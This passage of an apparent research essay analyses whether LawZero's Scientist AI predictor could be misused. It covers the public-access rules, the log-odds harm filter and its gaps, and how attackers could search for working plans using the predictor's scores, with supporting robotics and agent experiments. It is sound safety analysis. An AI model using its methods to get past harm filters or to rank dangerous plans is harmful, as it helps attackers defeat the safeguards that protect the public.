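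But the predictor's neutrality doesn't determine the whole system's goal. Suppose a grower's code scores plans only by yield, and the generator includes a plan that would drain a neighbour's well. The predictor could correctly estimate the effect on the well, but the code queries it only about yield. If that plan gives the highest yield, the code selects it. This problem of a badly specified goal can affect an attacker's system too. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that asking for action plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents even without a reward in training, because favouring the most probable plans may resemble maximizing a reward.

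The generator can also influence the result by leaving plans out. If a pump company's chatbot suggests only schedules that need its pumps, the estimator will rank those schedules without bias, but the grower will still buy a pump. The estimator can show that a claim about a plan is false, but it isn't designed to suggest a better plan that nobody asked about.

### The rules for public access

Since the predictor's neutrality doesn't stop misuse, LawZero would have to control who can use it and what they can ask. Fornasiere and colleagues say access will need to be restricted and regulated, but they think a safe public interface is feasible. They are optimistic that it may be enough to limit users to questions in "fact mode" and bar questions about the behaviour of agents. A second instance of Scientist AI would filter out questions that break these limits and any others likely to cause significant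 harm.

Fact mode refers to how the designers relabel the training data. A question in this mode is about whether something is true, not whether someone said or wrote it. The rule would stop the public from using the predictor as a substitute for a language model. It doesn't affect someone who already has a plan, because whether a plan would work is a factual question. An example is whether a greenhouse would reach its target yield if the grower followed a certain schedule.

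The ban on questions about agents deals with another way of getting plans from the predictor. It affects someone who brings a plan written elsewhere only if the plan's success depends on how other people respond.

How much the rule blocks depends on how strictly the provider reads it. The result of an auction depends on the other bidders, so a strict reading would block questions about which bid would win. It would also block many questions that the designers want the system to answer, including their own example of whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, which depends on how companies and households react. A looser reading that allows such questions would do little to stop people from testing their own plans. Even the strict reading would allow most questions about a plan's effects when its success depends mainly on physics, chemistry or biology.

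These two rules mostly prevent the predictor from acting as a proposer. If someone already has a proposer, protection against misuse depends mainly on the harm filter.

### The harm filter

The filter applies the guardrail's log-odds rule. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harmful event H by at least a threshold, which the 2026 paper calls α. A fall in the risk counts as no change.

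Suppose the probability of harm is 1 in 100,000 if the system withholds the answer and 1 in 10,000 if it releases it. The log-odds rise from about −11.5 to about −9.2, an increase of 2.3. A system with α = 2 withholds the answer, while one with α = 3 releases it. These values of α are only illustrations, since the paper leaves the choice to each system's designers.

| Probability of harm if withheld | Probability of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Result at α = 2 | Result at α = 3 |
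| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 0.7 | Release | Release |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.3 | Withhold | Release |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 50% | 85% | 1.7 | Release | Release |

For rare events, a rise of 2.3 means roughly a tenfold increase in probability, however small the starting risk. This makes the filter sensitive to unlikely catastrophes. It is less suitable for harms that are already likely. In the last row, an answer that raises the chance of harm from 50% to 85% would pass at both thresholds, although it adds far more absolute risk than the answers in the other rows. A provider concerned about such cases would need a much lower threshold.

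The filter applies to plans written elsewhere because it estimates the effects of releasing the answer, whoever wrote the plan. The plan is part of the question's context, which the filter's estimate normally includes. For the greenhouse schedules, releasing the answer would hardly change the chance of any serious harm. If a plan is dangerous, an accurate estimate of its chance of success could encourage someone to carry it out or help them choose a more effective one, and the filter's estimate should include that added risk.

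To do this, the filter has to predict what people will do with an answer, which is the kind of question the public is not allowed to ask. It also has to estimate what they would do without the answer. The filter measures only the difference between the two, so it may release an answer about a harmful plan if the predicted difference is small. Its decisions depend on the accuracy of these estimates, and selecting plans by their scores may make the estimates less reliable.

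The filter also doesn't cover harms that the designers leave out of H. A definition of harm that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the whole alignment problem (making AI systems do what people want), according to Bengio and colleagues, but they don't think their theorem needs a perfect definition. However, an attacker who searches through many plans applies optimization pressure, so gaps in the definition matter more for misuse than for the accidents the theorem covers.

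In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a guardrail that would allow for some of this ambiguity. It would check an action against several plausible readings of a safety rule and could block the action if it was likely to violate any of them. It could also refuse questions with an extremely improbable premise, especially where harm might result. This caution would make it more likely to refuse unusual but harmless plans. The 2026 rule also rests on the assumption that giving no answer is the safe choice. Withholding an answer can be risky, as with a flood forecast, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

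Many individually acceptable answers could also add up to a large risk. The threshold α applies to one answer at a time, while A_safe applies to the whole deployment, so keeping every answer below α doesn't guarantee that the total stays below A_safe. The designers would have to show how the individual risks combine. If the risks were additive, a total allowance of 3 shared equally among 1,000 answers would leave 0.003 for each, so no answer could raise the odds of harm by more than about 0.3%. Many useful answers might fail such a strict test.

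Bengio and colleagues suggest a fixed limit per answer or a running risk budget, and leave other schemes to future work. The filter can also take earlier questions into account, because its context may include past queries. A cap on the number of queries would limit how much any one user could learn, but it wouldn't identify which answers are dangerous in combination.

These rules work only where the provider controls access. Someone with a copy of the network could run it without the filter, and another developer could build a similar predictor with different rules, or none.

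LawZero's planned first product would expose less of the predictor than a public question-answering service would. According to Be Giant, Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems and blocks those too likely to cause harm. If customers see only whether an action was allowed or blocked, they learn something about the harm predicted from that action but very little about whether it would achieve their goal. An attacker who wanted to rank plans by their chance of success would need a service that also predicts success.

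## The view that protection depends on how hard good plans are to find

Even someone with unrestricted access to an honest predictor needs a source of plans. If none of the candidate plans would work, the code still picks the one with the highest score, and that plan fails. On the third view, leaving out action outputs therefore protects people to the extent that working plans are rare and hard to think of.

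Nobody seems to have defended this view of Scientist AI in full, so this version is reconstructed from work on related questions. The closest formal statement comes from research on language models that attempt a problem several times. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, separate coverage (whether any attempt is useful) from identifiability (whether the evidence is enough to tell which one). More attempts raise coverage without making the useful one easier to recognize, and no selection method can choose a useful candidate that was never generated. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, found the same limit in robotics. A model that predicts outcomes improved a robot's control policy when the policy already suggested some useful actions, but not when all its suggestions were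 poor.

An informal version of this view appears in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalized dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The Wentworth character says that the space of plans is exponentially large and most plans don't work, whereas he thinks many people imagine asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding perhaps half of them reasonable. He is explaining why it's hard to find a plan that is both effective and friendly to human values, not discussing attackers. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that the same argument would apply to beating a grandmaster at chess, where search programs do very well. Someone who holds the graded view can accept this objection, because that view implies that protection varies from task to task.

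### How many candidates an attacker needs

Suppose each candidate has probability p of working, independently of the others. All n candidates fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the attacker wants coverage of at least c, solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For a 95% chance of including at least one working plan, a generator needs 299 random candidates if 1 plan in 100 works, and about 3 million if 1 in a million works. When the fraction of plans that work, p, is small, the number needed is close to 3/p, so working plans that are ten times rarer take about ten times as many candidates.

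Three million candidates may not be much of an obstacle, since the predictor could score them in 50 minutes at a thousand queries a second. If the provider limited each user to 1,000 queries a day, the same search would take one user more than eight years. If only one plan in a trillion works, the search would take about 95 years even at a thousand queries a second. So unless queries are slow, expensive or capped, good plans have to be extremely rare for their rarity to offer protection.

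The value of p depends on the proposer as well as the task. Suppose exactly one of the grower's 10 billion watering schedules works. An enumerator that never repeats itself would have to go through 9.5 billion schedules to have a 95% chance of including the one that works. A language model that has read a lot about greenhouses might write the working schedule once in 1,000 attempts, and would need only about 3,000 attempts for the same chance. The difference is extreme in formal mathematics, where a random string of symbols would practically never pass a proof checker, yet the model that Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested produced a valid proof for 32.3% of a set of hard problems when given repeated attempts.

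The enumerator's one advantage is that it eventually reaches every plan on its list. A language model may have no chance of writing a working plan for some tasks. Suppose it has a 10% chance per attempt on half of all tasks and no chance on the other half. Putting its average success rate of 5% into the formula gives 95% coverage after 59 attempts, but its actual coverage can never exceed 50%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) likewise describes coverage as capped only by what the model could ever produce.

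An attacker can guard against one proposer's blind spots by taking turns among several. If only one of five proposers has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a working plan on each try, the attacker needs at most 1,495 candidates for a 95% chance of finding one, five times as many as with that proposer alone. This is a small increase for the protection it gives, but taking turns doesn't help if all five have the same blind spot.

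The formula also suggests a way to measure how much protection the missing action output provides. An agent would have learned during training to propose promising actions. Suppose it would find a working plan once in 10 attempts, while the attacker's own proposer does so once in 10,000. Without the agent, the attacker has to test about 1,000 times as many candidates. If the attacker's proposer is as good as the agent, the missing output adds almost no protection.

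### Rare plans need a very accurate evaluator

So far, this assumes that the predictor correctly identifies which plans would work. Suppose instead that it makes some mistakes, and that the scaffold accepts any plan whose score passes a threshold. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 would work. If the scaffold accepts 95% of the working plans and 1% of the others, it accepts 95 good plans and 999 bad ones, so only about 8.7% of the accepted plans would work.

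The table uses the same two acceptance rates throughout.

| Share of candidates that would work | Candidates for 95% coverage | Share of accepted plans that would work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 0.0095% |

Suppose half of the accepted plans must work. If 1 plan in 1,000 works, the scaffold can accept only about 1 in 1,050 of the bad plans. If 1 plan in a million works, it can accept only about 1 in 1.05 million of them. The tolerable error rate shrinks in proportion to p, the share of plans that work.

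Calibration doesn't solve this. A perfectly calibrated predictor that can only sort the plans into these two groups would give each plan in the accepted group an 8.7% probability of being good. That probability would be correct, but it wouldn't help the attacker find the good plans in the group.

How much this matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Plans the predictor accepts are about 87 times more likely to work than unscreened ones, so someone who can quietly try plan after plan would need about 12 attempts on average, compared with 1,000 without the predictor. But with only one attempt, they would have a more than 90% chance of failing.

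The attacker could also set a stricter threshold. If the threshold let through 20% of good plans and only 1 in 10,000 bad ones, two thirds of the accepted plans would work. The attacker would then need about 15,000 candidates to be 95% sure of accepting a good one, up from about 3,150. This works only if the predictor gives its highest scores mostly to good plans, but selecting for extreme scores also tends to select for the predictor's errors.

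Asking the same question many times would help if the errors were independent. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that repeated comparisons can turn a weak preference for the better candidate into a reliable choice. By their bound, a judge that is right 60% of the time would pick the wrong one of two candidates less than 0.3% of the time after 301 independent votes. But Q is stateless, so it would give the same answer all 301 times. Rewording the question might change the answer a little, though not if the same mistake affects every wording. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the general point that extra computing power alone can't separate right solutions from wrong ones that pass an imperfect check.

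Experiments with language models support the link between rarity and selection errors. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one correct sample eventually exceeded 95%, but three common ways of picking an answer stopped improving at around 100 samples. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that when few of the sampled solutions had the correct answer, the verifier often ranked an incorrect solution first.

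These systems used majority votes or learned judges, and a good Scientist AI predictor might do much better. *When More Sampling Hurts* calls a perfect, general verifier "the rare exception", found in a few areas such as formal proofs. LawZero wants to build something much closer to a general verifier. The more it succeeds, the less protection will come from attackers choosing the wrong plan, and the more it will depend on coverage, meaning whether the generated plans include a good one at all.

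### Using the scores to improve the proposals

The main reply to the graded view is that p can change. An attacker can use the scores from one batch of plans to improve the next. The cross-entropy method is a simple way to do this, and robotics researchers often use it for planning. According to *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020), Rubinstein and Davidson introduced it to estimate the probabilities of rare events, so it is well suited to a search for rare good plans.

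For the grower's ten-week schedule, with ten possible watering levels each week, it could work like this:

1. Give every level an equal chance, 10%, in every week.
2. Draw 1,000 schedules at random using those chances.
3. Score each schedule with the predictor.
4. Keep the best 70, known as the elite set.
5. For each week, set the new chance of each level to its share of the elite set. If 21 of the 70 schedules use level 4 in the first week, level 4 gets a 30% chance in that week.
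6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the chances have settled.

*Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives the update rule in step 5. The method can settle too early on a mediocre plan, so *CEoptim* (2015) describes a smoothed version that moves only part of the way from the old chances to the new ones. Batch sizes vary. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) mentions keeping the best 10 of 100 samples. In *SAGE*, Cheng, Zhang and Wang (2026) keep 30 of 300 and run 30 rounds, or about 9,000 evaluations each time their robot plans.

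To see how fast this can work, suppose one schedule is right and the score counts the weeks in which a candidate has the right level. A random schedule gets one week right on average. About 70 of the first 1,000 get at least three right, and these form the elite set. Each week in the next batch then has about a 32% chance of getting the right level, so the chance of drawing the whole schedule rises from 1 in 10 billion to roughly 1 in 90,000. After another round, each week's chance is about 62%, and roughly 1 schedule in 120 is completely right. The third batch will very probably contain the right schedule, after 3,000 queries in total.

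The proposer in this example began as a random number generator with no information about greenhouses, and everything it learned about good schedules came from the scores. This weakens the graded view considerably, because an attacker may not need a good proposer to start with.

A language model can replace the table of chances. In Google's AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly writes new candidates, and an automatic scorer guides the search towards better ones. The same method could work for plans in ordinary language, which don't divide neatly into ten steps with ten options each.

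### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scores

The cross-entropy method finds the schedule quickly because the score gives partial credit. If the score counts correct weeks, an even simpler program can find it. The program scores any starting schedule, then changes the level in the first week until the score rises. If a change lowers the score, the original level was right. It repeats this for the other nine weeks. Each of the ten weeks has at most nine alternatives to try, so the program needs at most 91 trials, including the one for the starting schedule.

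This is much like the board game Mastermind, in which one player guesses a hidden row of colours. *Playing Mastermind With Constant-Size Memory* (2011) studies the version in which the guesser learns only how many positions are right.

Now suppose the score is 1 for the right schedule and 0 for every other. A failed trial rules out only the schedule tried, so the search may need all 10 billion trials. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives (N + 1)/2 as the best possible average number of trials for N options, which is about 5 billion here. This limit holds for any method that learns only from scores. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that it rules out a fast solution by hill-climbing or evolutionary algorithms. The cross-entropy method also fails, because all 1,000 schedules in the first batch would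 almost certainly score 0. The choice of 70 would then be arbitrary, and the new chances would reflect only luck.

In their safety argument, Bengio and colleagues compare an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never produce to a needle in a haystack. They argue that finding it reliably takes optimization guided by "a signal of proximity". Their argument concerns the predictor's training, which is designed to lack such a signal, but an attacker searching for plans could use the predictor's own scores as that signal.

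Whether the predictor's scores help an attacker find a good plan depends on the question and the task. If a schedule close to the right one gives a yield close to the target, the attacker can ask for the chance of reaching half the target, three quarters, and so on, and combine the answers into one score, because the scoring rule allows any list of outcomes. But if nothing happens until every part of the plan is right, an ideal predictor that understood the task completely would give all the failing plans almost the same tiny probability.

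Q never returns exactly 0, so in principle the code could compare a probability of 1 in a billion with one of 1 in 10 million. An ideal predictor might give the higher probability to a plan that has more in common with plans known to work. But a trained network would have to be remarkably accurate at such small probabilities for the difference to be meaningful. The attacker could also score unfinished plans, if the predictor can estimate whether they have a successful completion.

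AlphaEvolve's results show how much the choice of score matters. One problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) involved arranging cylinders so that they touch. The search was faster and more successful when the score reflected the distances between the cylinders, not just how many touched. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) describes scores that measure how far an invalid structure is from satisfying the rules. Designing these scores took the most creativity and expertise, and their quality largely determined what the system could discover. An attacker might need similar expertise to choose the right intermediate outcomes to ask about.

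Giving plans partial credit for getting closer to the target can also mislead. Alrasheed and colleagues used the simulator itself as a perfect predictor for a simulated robot arm. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the hand and the objects closest to the target. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. The robot sometimes has to make a detour that can temporarily take it further from the target, such as moving its gripper into position before grasping. Looking ahead all the way to the target helped. Predicting directly whether a plan succeeds in the end would avoid this problem, but that is a harder prediction for a long plan.

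Better intermediate goals can make up for very poor proposals. Cheng and colleagues tested a robot that had to push a T-shaped block to a target position 150 steps away. With random initial proposals scored by their distance from the final goal, the robot succeeded 4.7% of the time. When they scored the same kind of proposals against nearby subgoals, success rose to 58.7%. Better initial proposals, still scored against the final goal, raised success to only 6.7%. On a second task, moving a cube, subgoal scoring again gave the larger gain, although better proposals helped more than with the block.

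The subgoals came from a model trained on thousands of expert demonstrations. Someone planning something nobody has done before would have no such demonstrations. The predictor might be able to estimate whether a plan would reach a given milestone, but someone would have to know which milestones lead to the goal.

### Which tasks the view counts as protected

On the graded view, the lack of action outputs gives the most protection when very few plans work, near misses score no better than other failures, and the attacker's plan generator is unlikely to find a working plan on its own. Protection is stronger still if failed attempts use up a lot of time or money or are easy to notice, because acting on a plan the predictor wrongly accepted then sets the attacker back further.

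Leaving out action outputs gives little protection when many plans work, since a few hundred candidates will probably include one that does. It also gives little protection when working plans are rare but results improve gradually as plans get closer to working, because the scores can guide the search. Long tasks are also exposed if each step has few options, the attacker can observe the result of one step before choosing the next, and the scores for single steps favour options that help complete the task.

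Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* reaches a similar list by studying what AI can learn. Wei argues that AI will solve any solvable task that is easy to verify. The best cases have clear right answers and checks that are fast, accurate, easy to run in large numbers, and able to rank solutions by quality. A good predictor could make checks fast and easy to run in large numbers for many tasks where they currently aren't. Wei gives the example of a novel diet, which takes one sentence to propose and years to test. Withholding action outputs would protect very little for a task like this, because plans are already easy to propose.

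Defenders would struggle to work out in advance which tasks are safe. To estimate p, they would have to know how many plans work, including those nobody has thought of, and how often an unknown proposer would write one. A task might also seem to give no partial credit only because nobody has yet found the right intermediate outcome to measure. The rarity of working plans protects a task only until somebody publishes one, since every later attacker can copy it.

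## Experiments that pair a separate proposer with a predictor

Robotics researchers often use predictors that have no action output. Such a predictor, called a world model, takes the current situation and a list of movements and predicts what would happen. A separate program, the proposer, has to suggest the movements. Researchers have measured what each part contributes by swapping in better and worse proposers or removing the predictor.

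How often the robot succeeds with and without the predictor is more informative than how accurate the predictions look. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can generate a plausible future without capturing what a robot's actions would change, and without improving the robot's decisions.

### A predictor that answers questions about movements

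In *Semantic World Models*, Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor that closely resembles Q by fine-tuning a model that answers questions about pictures to answer questions about the future. It takes a picture of some blocks on a table, a sequence of robot arm movements, and a question such as whether the red star will be touching the blue cube afterwards. The code reads the probability of "yes" or "no" from its output. Berg and colleagues compare it to a robot-control model in reverse, because it takes actions as input and produces language. It is much narrower than Q because it covers only simulated blocks. Its training answers came from a simulator that records where every block is.

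The code scores a sequence with the same weighted sum as in the greenhouse example. If the task is to push one block against another, the probability that the blocks will touch has a weight of 0.8, and the probability that they will be closer together has a weight of 0.2. The second term gives partial credit to movements that bring the blocks closer without making them touch.

The proposer was a separate network trained on 300 expert demonstrations of each task. On its own, it succeeded in 14.4% of attempts at five pushing tasks and 45.3% of attempts at three stacking tasks. When the predictor helped refine its proposals, success rose to 81.6% on pushing and 76.0% on stacking. With 50 attempts per task, the success rate for any single task is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, but the gains on pushing are far larger.

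To refine a proposal, the code works out how a small change to each movement would affect the score, then adjusts all the movements in the direction that raises it. It does this 10 times for pushing and 20 times for stacking. The robot then carries out the first 4 of the 16 movements, takes a new picture and starts again.

This method needs the predictor's weights, because the code works backward through the network to calculate how each movement affects the score. Someone who can only send queries would have to estimate those effects by changing one number at a time. A pushing sequence of 16 two-dimensional movements has 32 numbers, so each round of adjustments would take about 33 queries. That is slow but possible, unless the provider limits queries or rounds the probabilities too coarsely for small changes to show.

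Berg and colleagues also used a standard reinforcement learning method to train a network on their data to output actions directly. The network succeeded in only 9.2% of pushing attempts and 16% of stacking attempts. At least compared with this method, combining a predictor with a search worked better on the same data.

Designing the score took little expertise. Dropping the hand-chosen weights lowered average success by 2.4 points on pushing and raised it by 3.3 points on stacking. For four longer tasks, each with two pushes, the researchers showed GPT-5.1 examples of the predictor's training questions, then had it divide the task into stages and write the questions. The robot succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 56% using the researchers' own questions and 4% without the predictor. A language model may therefore be able to suggest intermediate outcomes to someone who doesn't know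 which ones to ask about, though stages are easier to identify for block pushing than for most plans.

### Starting from random movements

An attacker without a good proposer would have to start with something like an enumerator. The closest equivalent for a robot arm is a program that suggests random movements.

Berg and colleagues chose a robot's actions using only the predictor's scores. Their program ran a search much like the cross-entropy method, with 192 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. The robot succeeded in every attempt to touch a block or separate blocks, and in 97% of attempts to reach a cube.

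These tasks were easy. Harder ones need more samples, and Berg and colleagues found the method too slow for them. Scoring 128 sequences took about 4.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The full search scores 5,760, so it would take more than three minutes to plan movements that the robot carries out in less than two seconds. The delay would matter less for slower decisions, such as planning a greenhouse season.

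For three of the pushing tasks, they also refined random sequences with the gradient method. The averages for those tasks show how much the trained proposer was worth:

| Starting point | Predictor used? | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained proposer | No | 17% |
| Random movements | Yes | 51% |
| Trained proposer | Yes | 83% |

The predictor with random movements succeeded three times as often as the trained proposer alone. But the trained proposer still added 32 points when combined with the search.

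Cheng and colleagues tested the same two components on the T-shaped block and the cube, with targets 150 steps away. They compared random proposals with learned ones, and also removed the predictor and had the robot carry out the learned proposer's top-ranked proposal.

| Proposals | How the predictor scored them | T-shaped block | Cube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Distance from the final goal | 4.7% | 20.7% |
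| Random | Distance from a nearby subgoal | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| Learned | No predictor | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| Learned | Distance from a nearby subgoal | 64.7% | 67.3% |

With nearby subgoals, learned proposals scored only 6 points higher than random ones on the block and 16 points higher on the cube. Removing the predictor lowered scores much more, by about 49 and 66 points. However, the model that chose the subgoals had already done much of the planning, which helped the random proposals too.

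A third experiment, *GATS* (Williams and Nowicki, 2026), comes closer to a true enumerator. Its planner considers every action currently possible and predicts the results from exact rules, such as the rule that a resource must be acquired before it is used. On 100 small artificial tasks with dead ends and several routes to the goal, the planner solved all of them without calling a language model during planning. A tree search guided by a language model solved 92%, and a language model that chose one action at a time solved 64%.

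The planner had large advantages. The researchers had given it the rules, so it could calculate the shortest distance to the goal from any situation, and many of the tasks took only three to five steps. The language model, Llama 3.2, was also old by 2026 standards. The experiment shows that a simple program can plan better than a language model when the list of actions is short and the predictions are exact, but it doesn't show how often real tasks meet those conditions.

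Even with exact rules, the planner solved none of the tasks with one evaluation per step, 84% with five, and all of them with ten. It still solved every task when the researchers replaced the exact rules with statistics from earlier runs, so it didn't need hand-written rules for every action.

### Choosing among a policy's suggestions

Refining a proposal changes it, so the final plan is partly a product of the search. Alrasheed and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement in which the predictor only chooses among proposals. A policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements suggested eight sequences, the predictor estimated the outcome of each, and the robot carried out the start of the best one before looking again.

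Across sixteen simulated tasks, success rose from 65% to 77% and did not fall on any task. The gain depended on what the predictor had learned. On the seven tasks where the policy had the most room to improve, scoring candidates with an untrained predictor gave worse results than using the policy alone. The trained predictor achieved 82% of the gain from scoring candidates with the simulator itself, so more accurate predictions would have added little.

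Adding more candidates also soon stopped helping. On the same seven tasks, the researchers tried 1, 8, 16 and 32 candidates, and success peaked at 16. Extra candidates don't help if none of them includes an action that works. This seems to have happened in the handle-pulling task, where the policy failed in all 20 attempts on its own and in all 20 when the simulator chose among its suggestions.

A poor proposer can be worse than a random one. On four tasks similar to those the policy had trained on, the policy succeeded in 25% of attempts on its own and 49% when the predictor chose among its eight suggestions. A planner that started from random movements and used the predictor's scores to improve them succeeded in 99%, though it scored hundreds of candidates at each step instead of eight. Both systems received subgoals from an expert's run of the same episode.

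On four tasks with new objects or motions, all three methods had low success rates. The policy alone succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, the policy with the predictor in about 6%, and the planner that started from random movements in 10%.

### Looking far enough ahead

Much of the difficulty in these experiments arose because the predictor looked only five steps ahead, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Scoring by closeness to the target works poorly in that situation, even when a perfect simulator makes the predictions.

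When the target is twenty steps away, no five-step sequence can reach it, so the planner can only compare how close each one gets, and most end up about equally close. In one test, the relative spread between the candidates' scores was about twelve times smaller for a target twenty steps away than for one five steps away. In a drawer-closing task, an expert's movements even scored worse than about three quarters of the random alternatives.

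A predictor with 81 times as many parameters made better predictions but didn't extend the useful range. On three tasks where the planner always failed, ten times as many candidates didn't produce a single success in 60 attempts. Changing what the planner compared helped much more. Alrasheed and colleagues report these success rates for planning from random movements on the sixteen tasks:

| Planning method | Success |
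| --- | --- |
| Five-step lookahead, no new observations after the first | 23% |
| Five-step lookahead, new observation after each step | 30% |
| Thirty-step lookahead, new observations, same computation | 47% |
| Thirty-step lookahead, new observations, six times the computation | 52% |
| Five-step lookahead, new observations, subgoals five steps away | 76% |

Looking thirty steps ahead recovered part of the loss even with 17 candidates per round instead of 100. Nearby subgoals recovered more, but the researchers took them from an expert's completed run of the same episode, which is already a working plan. Alrasheed and colleagues describe finding subgoals without an expert as an open problem.

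### Language agents that simulate before acting

In software tasks, one language model can propose actions in words and another can predict what the computer would show next. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, tested this in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. At each step, the agent proposed five searches or clicks. A second model predicted the page each would lead to, and the agent picked the most promising action.

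With K candidates, this takes K + 2 model calls a step: one to propose, K to predict and one to choose. Five candidates therefore take seven calls, where an ordinary agent needs one. The researchers tried two versions of the predictor:

| Agent | No lookahead | First predictor | Improved predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 24.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 26.0% | 26.5% |

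On 200 tasks, these gains amount to between 14 and 22 extra purchases. Most of the improvement came from adding lookahead, and very little from improving the predictor. Using a stronger agent made more difference than either change. GPT-5 without lookahead succeeded in 39% of the tasks.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the predictions, because the agent with lookahead also reconsidered five options. Another experiment suggests that such extra deliberation can explain much of the benefit. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes up to eight actions, predicts what it would observe after each, and gives each prediction a penalty from 0 to 100 based on progress and risk. The agent then calls the language model a final time, with the predictions and penalties, to decide what to do. It also keeps notes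 on what worked and failed before.

In ALFWorld, a text-based set of household tasks such as cleaning and moving objects, this raised the success rate of an agent based on Gemma 4, an open-weight model, from 20.1% to 65.7%. With only one candidate action per step, the success rate was 60.4%. Choosing among eight candidates instead of one therefore solved only seven more of the 134 tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. With one candidate, the agent can still reject an action whose predicted result looks bad, and it still has its notes. Without the notes, the eight-candidate version succeeded in 56.7% of tasks.

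The full procedure took 6.72 seconds per step, compared with 0.51 seconds for the plain agent. The extra time would hardly be noticeable for a plan that takes days to carry out, but it adds up over a long search.

Lu and colleagues also prove a bound that separates the ways such a system can go wrong:

expected extra cost ≤ selection gap + coverage gap + 2ε + λ ln N

The extra cost is how much worse the chosen action is than the best possible one. The selection gap is how much worse the chosen action is than the weighted average of the candidates, and the coverage gap is how much worse the best candidate is than the best possible action. ε is the largest error in the predicted costs, N is the number of candidates, and λ sets how evenly the system spreads its weight over them.

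A better proposer shrinks the coverage gap, and a better predictor shrinks ε. The bound is loose, though. With the experiment's values, λ = 10 and N = 8, the last term alone is about 21 points on the 100-point cost scale, so the bound allows a substantial loss even if the predictions are perfect and the best action is on the list. It shows where errors can enter but not which source of error matters most.

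### Agents that gained little or got worse

Many agents do not benefit from having a predictor available. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes a test in which agents could decide at each step whether to act or to simulate first. Many agents rarely simulated, even when it would have improved their foresight, and larger or more capable models were less likely to do so. When agents did simulate, the benefits were inconsistent. Some looked at only one possible future, some relied on their own overconfident reasoning instead of the simulation, and some failed to compare the alternatives.

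These are mostly failures to use the predictor. An attacker's scaffold doesn't have to let an agent decide whether to query the predictor, because a few lines of code can score every candidate with it and pick the highest. The findings are therefore better evidence of how existing agents behave when given a predictor than of what the predictor makes possible.

Systems that routinely simulate can also fail. Lu and colleagues compared their own agent with two earlier ones, WorldEvolver and a training-free version of Imagine-then-Plan. They tested the agents on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a set of simple science experiments in text, with one attempt per task.

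| Language model and tasks | Plain agent | WorldEvolver | Imagine-then-Plan | Lu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4, household | 20.1% | 16.4% | 32.8% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 4, science | 31.1% | 32.2% | 36.7% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 14.9% | 24.6% | 6.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, science | 34.4% | 24.4% | 27.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, household | 38.8% | 24.6% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
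| GPT-5.4 mini, science | 52.2% | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.7% |

In 8 of the 18 comparisons, the agent with a predictor did worse than the plain agent. Researchers may tune their own system more carefully than its rivals, so the last column probably overstates how well their system performs, and the two columns before it may understate how well the rivals perform. Even so, their own agent did slightly worse than the plain one in one case.

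One likely reason is that the predictor had little information that the agent lacked. These systems use general language models without training them on the tasks, whereas the WebShop predictor was trained on about 70,000 recorded shopping sessions. With no other memory switched on, giving the predictor notes on past results raised success on the household tasks from 56.7% to 68.7% but lowered it on the science tasks from 38.9% to 36.7%.

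Robots can also do worse with a predictor. Berg and colleagues compared their system with one that generated a video of the future and then answered questions about it. The video predictor helped on the ordinary pushing tasks but made no difference to average success on the tasks with two pushes. On a stacking task with an unfamiliar background colour, the robot succeeded 62% of the time without a predictor, 28% with the video predictor and 72% with the team's own question-answering predictor.

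These negative results offer only limited reassurance about Scientist AI, because its designers want a predictor that knows much more about the world than the proposer does. In most of the language agents here, the predictor knew less than the proposer.

### Generating and scoring scientific designs

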